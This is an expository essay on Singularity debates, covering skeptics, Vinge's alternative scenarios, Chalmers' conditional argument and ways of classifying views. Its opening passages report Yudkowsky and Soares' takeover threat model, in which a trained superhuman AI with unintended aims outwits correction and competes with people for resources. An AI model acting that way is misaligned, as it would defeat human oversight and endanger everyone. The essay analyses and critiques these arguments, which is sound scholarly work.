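Yudkowsky has since become much more pessimistic than Joy was. The institute he co-founded to hasten the Singularity was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 he and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

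Their argument starts from how developers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, instead of writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what aims the system has acquired. It may perform well for reasons that stop applying later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy. People then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A superhuman machine whose aims differed from what its makers intended would have no reason to keep people alive, and it would have uses for the matter and energy they need. Because it could outwit any attempt to correct it, its makers would have to get its aims right the first time.

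The comparison with evolution shows that training can miss its target, but not that missing it must be fatal. Unlike evolution, developers can examine a system, test it and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can only run these tests on systems too weak to take over, and that methods that work on those systems may fail on a stronger one. This is a serious problem that nobody has shown how to rule out, but it justifies great uncertainty about what a stronger system would do, rather than near certainty that it would kill everyone.

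Joy feared bad people with powerful tools, accidents with replicators, and a gradual displacement that nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares think the builders' character hardly matters, because careful and reckless companies alike would lose control of the machine. Self-replication is central to Joy's case but secondary in theirs, because they think the danger comes from intelligence. They also differ from Joy about succession. Yudkowsky has never objected to minds greater than human ones, but he thinks the machines now in prospect would probably care about nothing that people value. Their account of how people would die is closest to Moravec's, in which something more capable competes with them for resources, though Moravec was far calmer about it.

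The two cases also differ on how easily the danger can spread. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to create it, which made relinquishment hard to enforce. The most advanced AI systems require huge numbers of specialized chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose an international treaty that would supervise large collections of chips and stop the development of more capable systems, with military force against a violator as a last resort. Their plan is more practical to enforce than Joy's, although it would need agreement among rival powers and would carry a risk of war.

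The advantage would shrink as computing got cheaper. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every eighteen months, as it has by Kurzweil's figures, a project that costs a billion dollars today will cost about ten million in ten years, and better methods would lower the price further. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also ban the publication of research into more efficient AI techniques. Like the limits on knowledge that Joy proposed in 2000, this ban is open to Kurzweil's objection that the research would continue in secret.

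## Why do skeptics doubt that change will accelerate dramatically?

Skeptics doubt the acceleration that Kurzweil and Joy both expected, though those two disagreed about what it would do to people. The scheme's representative skeptic is Cullen Murphy, then managing editor of *The Atlantic Monthly*, but the piece that earned him the label remains unidentified, so this section takes the skeptics' case from other writers.

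Skeptics attack different parts of the forecast. Some deny that technology has been speeding up. Others accept the past trend but expect it to flatten, or doubt that machines could keep it going by designing better machines. A few mostly criticize the believers, accusing them of having found a substitute for religion. Not all skeptics call the Singularity impossible. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson allows that people might build superintelligent machines within a century, but he thinks this is less likely than his fellow enthusiasts suppose and does not excuse neglecting war, poverty or disease in the meantime.

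Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes over whether human-level AI would transform society are much more about the history and future of technological change than about the machines. That describes the older skeptics well, since several hardly discuss how AI works.

### Did earlier generations see more change?

Kurzweil, as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that people do not notice acceleration because they judge the rate of change by their most recent experience, so even those who have lived through a speed-up expect the latest rate to continue. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, answered in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) by considering a longer period. He compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, nuclear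 power, plastics, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent during her life. By comparison, Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the arrival of the information age and the contraceptive pill, and had watched men walk on the Moon, although little had come of the landings.

Other writers tell the same kind of story. Scientific American's *Despite What You Might Think, Major Technological Changes Are Coming More Slowly* recalls that Charles Lindbergh dined with Orville Wright in 1927 and attended the launch of Neil Armstrong's flight to the Moon in 1969. Bisson, in *the singularity*, a short editorial by a science-fiction writer, claims that the great break has already happened and everyone missed it. His mother's generation grew up with firelight and horses and lived to see a world where no two cities were more than a long day's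 journey apart. In *Slow Forward*, the writer David Bodanis (2006) found that daily life had hardly changed, although the people he met when *Discover* magazine sent him to Silicon Valley all believed that technology was arriving faster than ever. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* (2019), from a Washington think tank, blames the impression of speed on too many TED talks.

These comparisons depend heavily on which changes are listed. One reader of Nordmann's article wrote that he agreed with it at first but changed his mind as he tried to list the changes since about 1957. His list ran to well over a hundred items, including container shipping, pacemakers, satellite navigation, MRI scanners and nearly painless dentistry. Many small changes may add up to a few large ones, but nobody has a way to measure the importance of the refrigerator against that of the search engine. Nordmann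 was also wrong to write that illness and death from cancer and stroke continued "practically unabated". In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from cancer had been falling since 1991, and the rate from stroke had been falling for decades.

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner tried to measure the rate of innovation instead of relying on such impressions. He took a historical list of important innovations and divided the number in each period by the world's population. He did something similar with American patents and the American population. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* reports that he concluded the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. John Horgan, the science journalist who wrote that piece, is a skeptic too, but he thought Huebner sounded "as kooky as Kurzweil".

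Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing the number of innovations by population. The world had nearly five times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the number of innovations could have quadrupled and his rate would still have fallen. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so the total is a better guide to how fast life changes. The rate per head is more useful for measuring how many people it now takes to produce an innovation. Recent entries in any such list are also less reliable, because historians may need decades to recognize which inventions were important.

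Even if Huebner and Nordmann are right, their evidence weakens Kurzweil's argument more than Good's. Kurzweil projects a historical trend forward, so his argument depends on that trend being real. Good argued that a machine able to design machines would start a new process, which could begin after a century of acceleration or stagnation. In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, the writer Freddie deBoer comes close to answering this point. He grants that people may be right to see machine learning as the key technology, but finds continuous exponential growth much less credible once one admits that progress stalled over the past half-century. The stall is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's smooth curve, but it is weak evidence about a technology that did not exist for most of that time.

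### Will the curve bend?

A second group of skeptics accepts that some technologies have grown exponentially but questions why anyone expects that growth to continue. Nordmann thought Moore's law was a poor model for anything else. It held partly because the semiconductor industry had adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Nobody had made a comparable plan for medicine or brain science, yet enthusiasts applied the same curve to both.

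Nordmann's example was the brain-machine interface, a device that reads signals from the brain. In 2002 such devices let people send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and by 2006 people could send 40 bits a minute, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 people would communicate with computers this way as fast as they speak. Nordmann replied that sending each bit took great concentration, and that removing the effort would require knowing far more about how thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

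The enthusiasts' prediction did not come true by the date they gave, but the obstacle Nordmann described proved less difficult than he expected. In 2023, teams at Stanford and at the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that turned a paralyzed person's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The implants recorded the signals that control the muscles of speech, so the teams did not have to decode thoughts.

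Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, has made the most systematic case that change will slow. He compiled lists of milestones from the origin of the universe to the internet, and Kurzweil used these data for one of his own charts of acceleration. Modis fitted a logistic S-curve to them, which put the present near the midpoint, where change is fastest and about to slow. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the milestones are consistent with both men's views and the fit cannot settle which is right. Modis's estimate of the curve's ceiling also depends on a few recent events and on judgments about which of them rank with the invention of writing as milestones.

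World population gives the skeptics a clearer example because it has an obvious unit. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to the historical record, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, a few years after the model appeared. In 2026 the population is a little over eight billion, and demographers expect it to level off at around 11 billion or even decline.

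In 2001, Smart answered such examples by calling limits on biological growth "astonishingly irrelevant" to information processing. He argued that computing outlives each material it runs on, and he applied this argument to all of cosmic history. In his account, computation moved from atoms to DNA, then to neurons, to ideas passed between people, and finally to machines, with each stage using less space, energy and time for a given computation. But this record is biased, since people can only look back on the sequence that led to them.

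People disagree about how unusual faster-than-exponential growth is. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. He wrote that exponential growth is common and that computing is remarkable only for how fast it has grown, doubling about 33 times in fifty years. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity.

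Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed that last claim in a comment under Felten's post. He wrote that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run, and that population growth rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever. He thought the useful question was whether limits on technology have already stopped the rise, or whether the economy could still grow at 10 or even 100 percent a year. It would double about every seven years at 10 percent, and every year at 100 percent. Most people would call that a singularity, although no quantity becomes infinite. Felten's argument does not rule this out, and neither does the history of population, which followed a roughly hyperbolic path for thousands of years before its growth slowed.

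### Can machines keep improving machines?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, which many skeptics deny, but he disputes the growth expected afterwards. The believers he discusses expect machines hundreds of times as intelligent as people, or as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. Thorstad calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

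His main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the careless fish near the surface are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent.

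The example closest to AI is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, found that research productivity in this area fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, halving roughly every ten years. Research productivity is the progress that a given research effort yields. Transistor counts kept doubling only because companies kept putting more people and money into the work.

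Thorstad uses this finding against Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simple model of an intelligence explosion. In the model, the speed at which a machine's intelligence rises equals the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the effort each further unit requires ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom assumes that the machine's contribution to the effort grows with its intelligence, and that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to its intelligence. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting value just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

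Those numbers follow if the human designers alone would double I every eighteen months and the machine at first contributes as much effort as they do. The rule is then dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k is 0.0385 a month. Changing only the assumption about recalcitrance leads to very different outcomes, even when the initial speed is the same.

| Month | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises with I |
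| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 18 | infinite | 3 | 2.1 |
| 60 | no value | 19 | 4.3 |
| 120 | no value | 202 | 7 |

Bostrom supports the first column with Moore's law. He supposes that capacity doubled every eighteen months while effort stayed about the same. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold, so recalcitrance was increasing, and that the model would therefore not give even exponential growth.

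His reply is hasty, because the eighteenfold figure measures effort per doubling, while recalcitrance in Bostrom's model is effort per unit. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they grew about three millionfold. A doubling at the end therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for eighteen times the effort. On average, each doubling took about 14 percent more work than the one before. If a machine's intelligence rose in step with its transistors, and its design work in step with its intelligence, there would still be an explosion, because the effort available would double each time while the effort needed rose by 14 percent.

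Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends on his argument that intelligence does not rise in step with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If that relationship holds for intelligence generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow far faster than exponentially.

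Whether the performance gains were linear depends on the unit. Chess players use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means a player can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time. An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better machine can do the research that leads to the next one, which neither transistor counts nor Elo points measure.

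The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a more intelligent designer produces a proportionately better design, and pointed to the gap between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person, who would not have. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so greater general intelligence may not bring greater skill at designing machines. This is a good objection to the claim that the proportion always holds, but an intelligence explosion would only need it to hold until machines were much more intelligent than people.

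The argument from bottlenecks is harder for believers to dismiss. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the other tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Speeding up the nine-tenths a hundredfold makes the whole process 9.2 times faster, so further improvement adds little. Building a better AI involves mining materials, constructing chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and generating electricity, as well as writing software. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. His argument is persuasive against Bostrom's faster scenarios, which take minutes, hours or days, but less so against dramatic acceleration in general, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

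The argument from physical limits has a similar weakness. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more energy through a chip would overheat it. Growth of this kind must therefore end somewhere, but it could end just above human intelligence or far above it.

Most of Thorstad's evidence predates the language models now in use. AI systems have since become much better at programming and mathematics, and their developers use them to help build the next generation, so Good's loop now has some basis in practice. But developers have also spent far more on chips, data and staff, and Bloom and his co-authors found that rapid progress in semiconductors likewise depended on rapidly growing effort. To distinguish this pattern from Good's loop, researchers would need to know how much progress each unit of effort yields, and whether that yield falls as machines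 supply more of the effort.

### Is a boom in computing a boom in everything?

AI could improve very quickly without technology as a whole doing the same. The economist William Nordhaus examined the connection between the two in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). Thorstad says that economic versions of the singularity hypothesis, such as the one Nordhaus examined, make weaker claims than Good's and deserve serious consideration.

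In Nordhaus's analysis, much depends on how easily computing can substitute for other inputs. Suppose an economy uses computing, C, and everything else, R, to produce output Y = (½C^ρ + ½R^ρ)^(1/ρ), where a higher ρ means that the two inputs are easier to substitute for each other. All three quantities start at 1, and then C rises to 1,000 while R stays the same. If the inputs are poor substitutes (ρ = −1), output almost doubles, and no amount of extra computing can raise it above 2 because the supply of everything else limits production. If they are good substitutes (ρ = ½), output rises about 266-fold.

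Good substitutes would show up in economic statistics before growth took off. Productivity growth should be rising, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus checked these and several other signs, mainly in American data, and concluded that the Singularity was not near because most were negative. Productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had risen, but slowly enough to put any singularity many decades away.

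Tests like these are strong evidence against the claim that the economy is already accelerating. They are weaker as a forecast because they assume that computing will substitute for labor roughly as easily as it has in the past. A spreadsheet cannot replace a plumber or a research chemist, but a machine that could do any job would make computing a good substitute for labor, and past data would give little warning of the change. Nordhaus's data also end before language models came into wide use, so the tests need repeating.

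Bloom and his co-authors give another reason to distinguish progress in AI from progress in technology as a whole. They found that ideas became harder to find much more steeply in the American economy overall than in semiconductors, relative to how much each improved. By their estimates, once chips become twice as good, a further one percent improvement takes about 15 percent more research than it did before. Once the economy's technology overall becomes twice as productive, a further one percent takes more than eight times as much. So a supply of machine researchers large enough to keep progress in chips accelerating might not be enough to do the same for housing, medicine and transport. People who run AI companies and people who complain that daily life has hardly changed may both be accurately describing what they see around them.

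### Faith, motive and John Horgan

Some critics discuss the believers more than the growth they predict. First Things' *Singularity Watch* repeats the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*'s description of the Singularity as "the Rapture for geeks" and its complaint that the forecast dates are conveniently early enough to offer the forecasters everlasting life. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. In *Scientific American*, Horgan also compares the belief to religion. He writes that he knows smart, accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but their faith does not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. He thinks the same is true of the Singularity and the eminent people who believe in it.

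Horgan is right that a claim's truth does not depend on how eminent its supporters are, but it does not depend on their motives either, however unflattering. A patient who longs for a drug to work is a poor judge of it, but the longing does not affect the result of a clinical trial. Whether machines can design better machines depends on hardware, software and the difficulty of the research, not on whether people fear death. The religious explanation also does not fit pessimists such as Joy, who expected much the same machines as Kurzweil but hated the prospect.

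Motive does matter when people have to take a forecaster's word. Nordmann thought they increasingly have to, because large projects combine so many fields that even the experts must trust one another's claims. A biologist who would challenge an inflated promise about cells may accept one about computers, especially when both fields need the same grant. A reader who can't check Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power has reason to ask what answer Kurzweil would prefer. That is a reason to look for a better estimate, but it doesn't show that his is too low or too high.

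In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit in San Jose, where he was the "token skeptic" and treated the movement as a joke. Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies, and Horgan listed areas of research that were not advancing, including cancer, schizophrenia and how brains produce minds.

In the essay, dated October 25, 2025, he writes that the movement now scares him because of ChatGPT and Donald Trump. ChatGPT surprised him. He still calls such systems "automated-plagiarism algorithms" and expects the investment bubble to burst, but he thinks they are here to stay and are already changing the culture. Several of the world's richest men had also adopted some version of the Singularity and grown close to Trump, who had promoted investment in AI and cut its regulation.

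Horgan has not changed his mind about the science. He says the limits of science are as evident as ever, and that there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008. His claim about cancer is too strong. Drugs that turn the immune system against tumors reached patients in 2011, and they have kept alive many people with advanced melanoma who would previously have died within a year or so. But these drugs are far from enough to support a forecast of superhuman minds and endless life, and Horgan's other examples are stronger.

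Horgan fears what believers do in pursuit of a future he does not expect. He cites Sam Altman's remark that once a powerful superintelligence exists, "addressing climate change will not be particularly difficult". Horgan replies that the server farms needed to build it use large amounts of energy and water and make climate change worse. He also blames AI for replacing workers, helping governments and companies watch and manipulate people, and feeding an arms race between the United States and China. All of this could happen even if technology as a whole did not accelerate.

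## What do those who withhold judgment say?

People who think the evidence shows less than Kurzweil, Joy or the skeptics claim can be uncertain about four things: whether acceleration will happen, when it will happen, whether it would be good, and whether anyone can know in advance what it would lead to. Someone who is sure that superhuman machines are coming may not know the decade, and even someone who is sure of the decade may not know whether people will survive.

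Vinge's views differed on each of these questions. He thought the Singularity was likely and gave a 25-year range for its arrival. He was hopeful about one version of it and frightened by another, and he believed nobody could know what would come afterwards. He also described in detail how his forecast might fail.

### Vinge's alternatives to the Singularity

At the 2005 conference on accelerating change, Vinge said the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing", though he thought it the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a person who gave catastrophe a 40 percent chance, the Singularity 35 percent and everything else 25 percent could agree with it.

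Vinge thought software was the most likely point of failure. Half in jest, he proposed a counterpart to Moore's law, named after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Under his rule, the effectiveness of software can rise only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If effectiveness is 3 on a machine with a thousand units of computing power, it is 6 with a million units and 12 with a trillion. Exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear improvement, the pattern Thorstad later cited from chess, Go and weather forecasting. Vinge offered no way to measure effectiveness, so nobody can test his rule as it stands.

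In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge described how the Singularity might fail to happen. In his scenario, large software projects fail so badly that money cannot hide it. Customers stop asking for faster chips because they cannot use them, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law ends before chips reach any physical limit. Research on new materials then stagnates for lack of better computers. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 still asking where the Singularity was.

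Vinge described three futures that might follow. In "A Return to MADness", named after mutually assured destruction, nations return to nuclear confrontation and eventually fight. In "The Golden Age", a smaller population lives well for thousands of years. The Long Now Foundation, which hosted the talk, puts that population at about 3 billion in its summary. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilization down and it recovers. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. So someone who expects no Singularity still has to ask whether the future will be good.

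Vinge also wanted people to look for early signs of which future was coming. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he told a conference of computer professionals that signs of failure would include ever more bloated software with ever less benefit, and the collapse of enormous projects. Signs of an approaching Singularity would include programming that resembled training, teaching or evolution more than engineering. Developers now produce their most capable AI systems by training, so this sign of an approaching Singularity has appeared. It counts against the failure Vinge had in mind, in which nobody gets beyond software engineering, but it is much weaker evidence of how far trained systems can go.

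### Gradual and abrupt onset

Vinge's judgment of whether the Singularity would be good depended mainly on its speed. He saw many reasons for hope about a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A "hard takeoff" would take perhaps less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He thought this would be more like an avalanche or an earthquake than a social change, and probably impossible to plan for. It might start by accident in a harmless experiment, or at the climax of an arms race.

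Vinge wanted to make a soft takeoff more likely, so he favored intelligence amplification, which means using technology to make people more capable. Researchers whose abilities were growing might keep up with events and retain some control. His friend Mike Gannis objected that people carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history in their brains, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge accepted this as a real danger and proposed keeping the research public and spreading its benefits widely, because he trusted humanity as a whole more than any small group.

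Vinge had ranked the possibilities seven years earlier, in an email discussion from which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen posts. He called betting on such things "really foolish", but he ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small, connected computing devices, as the most likely. Second came no Singularity at all, because of unmanageable software, and slower routes, including intelligence amplification, came lower. This ranking would make him a pessimist, since he could hardly be hopeful about the future he put first. But he gave no probabilities, so he may have thought even that future less likely than not.

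### Five years or five hundred

In March 2002 John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied to Kurzweil on the website Edge. He agreed that people would build human-level AI and that it would revolutionize society, but he objected to putting a date on it. He thought it required fundamental conceptual advances and might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take as long as 500. Kurzweil could extrapolate the growth of computing power, but there is no comparable trend for predicting conceptual advances.

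A range that wide gives little guidance unless someone says how the probability is spread across it. If every year between the fifth and the five-hundredth is equally likely, the chance of human-level AI within fifty years is about 9 percent. If every doubling of the wait is equally likely, the chance is 50 percent. McCarthy's doubt about the far end of the range suggests that he did not consider every year equally likely. Still, two people who both say "five years or 500" could disagree about whether their children need to prepare.

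McCarthy was also a skeptic by one test, because he denied that progress was accelerating. Like Nordmann after him, he thought an earlier period had seen more change. The nineteenth century brought railroads, the telegraph, anesthesia and the germ theory of disease, and he thought people would find it much harder to live for a month without its inventions than without those of the twentieth. He thought history had happened to turn out that way, and did not conclude that progress must keep slowing. Although he doubted the trend, he expected the revolution and declined to say when it would come. The scheme has only one label for these three opinions.

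### Can anyone know what comes afterwards?

Robin Hanson organized the most thorough early criticism of Vinge's ideas. He invited 34 people to comment in 1998, and 13 did, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the email list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to transform human life through technology.

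The critics disagreed with Vinge about different things. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected a surge rather than a singularity. He did not think superintelligence would follow quickly or transform the world overnight, because even a superhuman mind would need money, experiments and people's cooperation. Yudkowsky, then still an enthusiast, thought the Singularity was nearly unavoidable and would be good. He admitted that he could not model what superhuman minds would do, but argued that they would be better than people at working out what is right. This argument assumes that there are moral facts to discover, and he conceded that he might be fatally wrong if there are none.

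Vinge noticed that his usual audiences doubted whether machines could ever match people, while these critics mostly attacked his claim that the results would be unknowable. Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means people don't know what will happen and can't find out. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to bring about a good outcome, because nobody could tell which actions led to one. He thought the builders' values would largely determine what superintelligent machines did, so people could predict something about the future by asking who would build the machines and what those builders wanted.

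Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that a prediction can be useful without being certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would win, but everyone had good reason to think he was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. The laws of physics also limit any machine, however intelligent, and people can study those limits now. Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing of human society, but its crude rule of avoiding large animals works on humans too. People might likewise predict some simple things about minds far beyond their own.

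These objections defeat the claim that nothing can be known, but Vinge did not always make that claim. During the debate, he argued only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued, and that further progress would then be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson gave up in frustration, complaining that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In 2005 Vinge again called the aftermath "less knowable", but by 2007 he was saying that people could no more imagine it than a flatworm could imagine opera. The weaker claim, that the aftermath is harder to know, is easier to defend and gives no reason to stop asking what might happen.

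### An argument with conditions attached

In *The Singularity*, a paper published in 2010, David Chalmers showed how someone can defend a strong claim about superintelligence without predicting that it will happen. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for machines far more intelligent still. His argument has three premises:

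1. People will build AI before long, unless a "defeater" stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again with that exception.

It follows that, barring defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others involve motives, since people might decide against building such machines, governments might forbid it, or the machines might not want successors.

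The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument. Writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he complained that Chalmers would not define his terms and had attached the same escape clause to every premise. The published paper does define them, and it limits the escape clause. A machine's inability to design a better one would make the third premise false rather than fall under the clause. Without this limit, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

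A person can accept the argument and still think superintelligence unlikely. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that it would arrive if nothing interfered, and sees a 40 percent chance that something will interfere. If the two judgments are independent, the chance of superintelligence is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. Chalmers gave no such figure. He thought interference would most likely be a matter of motive, but that it was far from obvious there would be any. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

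Chalmers was cautious about dates too. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. "Within centuries" sets only a latest date, but the philosopher Jesse Prinz, in a reply, took it to mean that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone then alive.

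Chalmers wrote that "we are uncertain about both facts and values" when judging whether the result would be good. He distinguished what would be good for a particular person and those they care about from what would be good from a neutral standpoint. It would plausibly be bad for people if more intelligent beings replaced humanity entirely, but someone who thinks the value of a life rises with its intelligence and complexity could argue that the world as a whole had become better. No discovery about computers would settle that question, so a person could know exactly what was coming and still be unsure whether it would be good.

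### One set of beliefs, four labels

Even someone who can put a number on every doubt may be hard to classify. Suppose a person gives dramatic acceleration a 55 percent chance and, if it comes, a 70 percent chance of going well. The chance of a good acceleration is then 0.55 × 0.70, or 38.5 percent, and the chance of a bad one is 0.55 × 0.30, or 16.5 percent. The remaining 45 percent goes to no acceleration, and four reasonable rules would give this person four different labels.

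| Rule | Figures that decide it | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go by the likeliest of the three outcomes | No acceleration 45%, good 38.5%, bad 16.5% | Skeptic |
| Go by the expected result if acceleration comes | 70% good, 30% bad | Optimist |
| Treat any chance of disaster above 10% as decisive | Bad 16.5% | Pessimist |
| Require one outcome to exceed one half | Largest is 45% | Uncertain |

Under the first rule, this person counts as a skeptic even though they think acceleration is more likely than not. The rule separates good acceleration from bad but treats every future without acceleration as one outcome. Vinge's scenarios show how arbitrary that grouping is. If the 45 percent is split evenly between steady progress and collapse, each gets 22.5 percent, good acceleration becomes the most likely outcome, and the same person counts as an optimist with no change in their beliefs.

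The optimist's label depends on how bad a disaster would be. With a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster, the expected value is positive if the two matter equally. But if a disaster would be three times as bad as success would be good, the expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3, or −0.2, and the same rule classifies this person as a pessimist. The label changes when a disaster is about 2.3 times as bad, and many people would rate human extinction far worse than that.

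Asking this person for a firmer opinion would not help, because their opinion is already exact. The four rules serve different purposes. Someone betting on the future might use the first, and someone responsible for public safety might use the third.

### Is uncertainty a stance at all?

One objection is that uncertainty cannot define a group, because everyone has some. Kurzweil does not rule out disaster, and Aaronson, a skeptic, does not rule out superintelligent machines. The group would include nearly everyone unless it were limited to people with great doubt. Someone would then have to decide how much doubt is enough, and the example shows that the choice of rule can determine a person's label.

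Hanson complained more sharply in a 1998 post, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, that Vinge's willingness to admit that the transition might be slower marked him as a reasonable person but was no substitute for an analysis supporting his radical claim. Admitting that one may be wrong is easy. A person who says only that anything could happen has made no claim that evidence could count against.

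The best reply is that uncertainty can change what a person does. Vinge told his audience at USENIX to distrust any single grand projection, work out several credible futures and watch for signs of each. He also wanted much cheaper access to space, so that people could start self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, and research into longer healthy lives, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would take the distant future seriously. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who can build equipment without semiconductors, in case a common fault or attack disabled the world's chips at once.

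Much of this would look pointless to someone certain that the Singularity was near, since Vinge thought it made long-term planning impractical. Someone certain that it would never come would have little reason to worry about hard takeoffs. A person who is unsure has a reason to work on both long-term plans and the risk of a hard takeoff. Uncertainty then leads to different actions from either kind of certainty, provided that the person actually divides their effort.

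Other practical advice is less distinctive. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom argued that a substantial probability of machines outsmarting people within fifty years was enough to justify serious attention. Chalmers thought even a small chance of a singularity was enough. Optimists and pessimists could agree with both, because the advice depends on how much is at stake.

Preparing for several outcomes also works only when the preparations are compatible. A government can fund both space research and AI safety research, but it cannot both allow and forbid the work that Joy wanted scientists to give up. A government that waits for better evidence while that work continues is in practice allowing it.

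## How else have positions on the Singularity been classified?

The four stances depend on whether people expect dramatic acceleration and whether they would welcome it. Since 2005, other writers have sorted positions by how much control people will have, what would drive the change, who would become superintelligent, and who stands to gain from the forecast.

### Garreau's Heaven, Hell and Prevail

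In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the *Washington Post* journalist Joel Garreau considered what might follow if genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology kept improving exponentially. He defined three scenarios in the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*. In Heaven, something far grander replaces humanity within two generations. In Hell, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years. In Prevail, the outcome is not fixed in advance, and people's values and choices shape it through many setbacks. Kurzweil represents Heaven, Joy represents Hell, and Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer who had criticized the "cybernetic totalists", represents Prevail.

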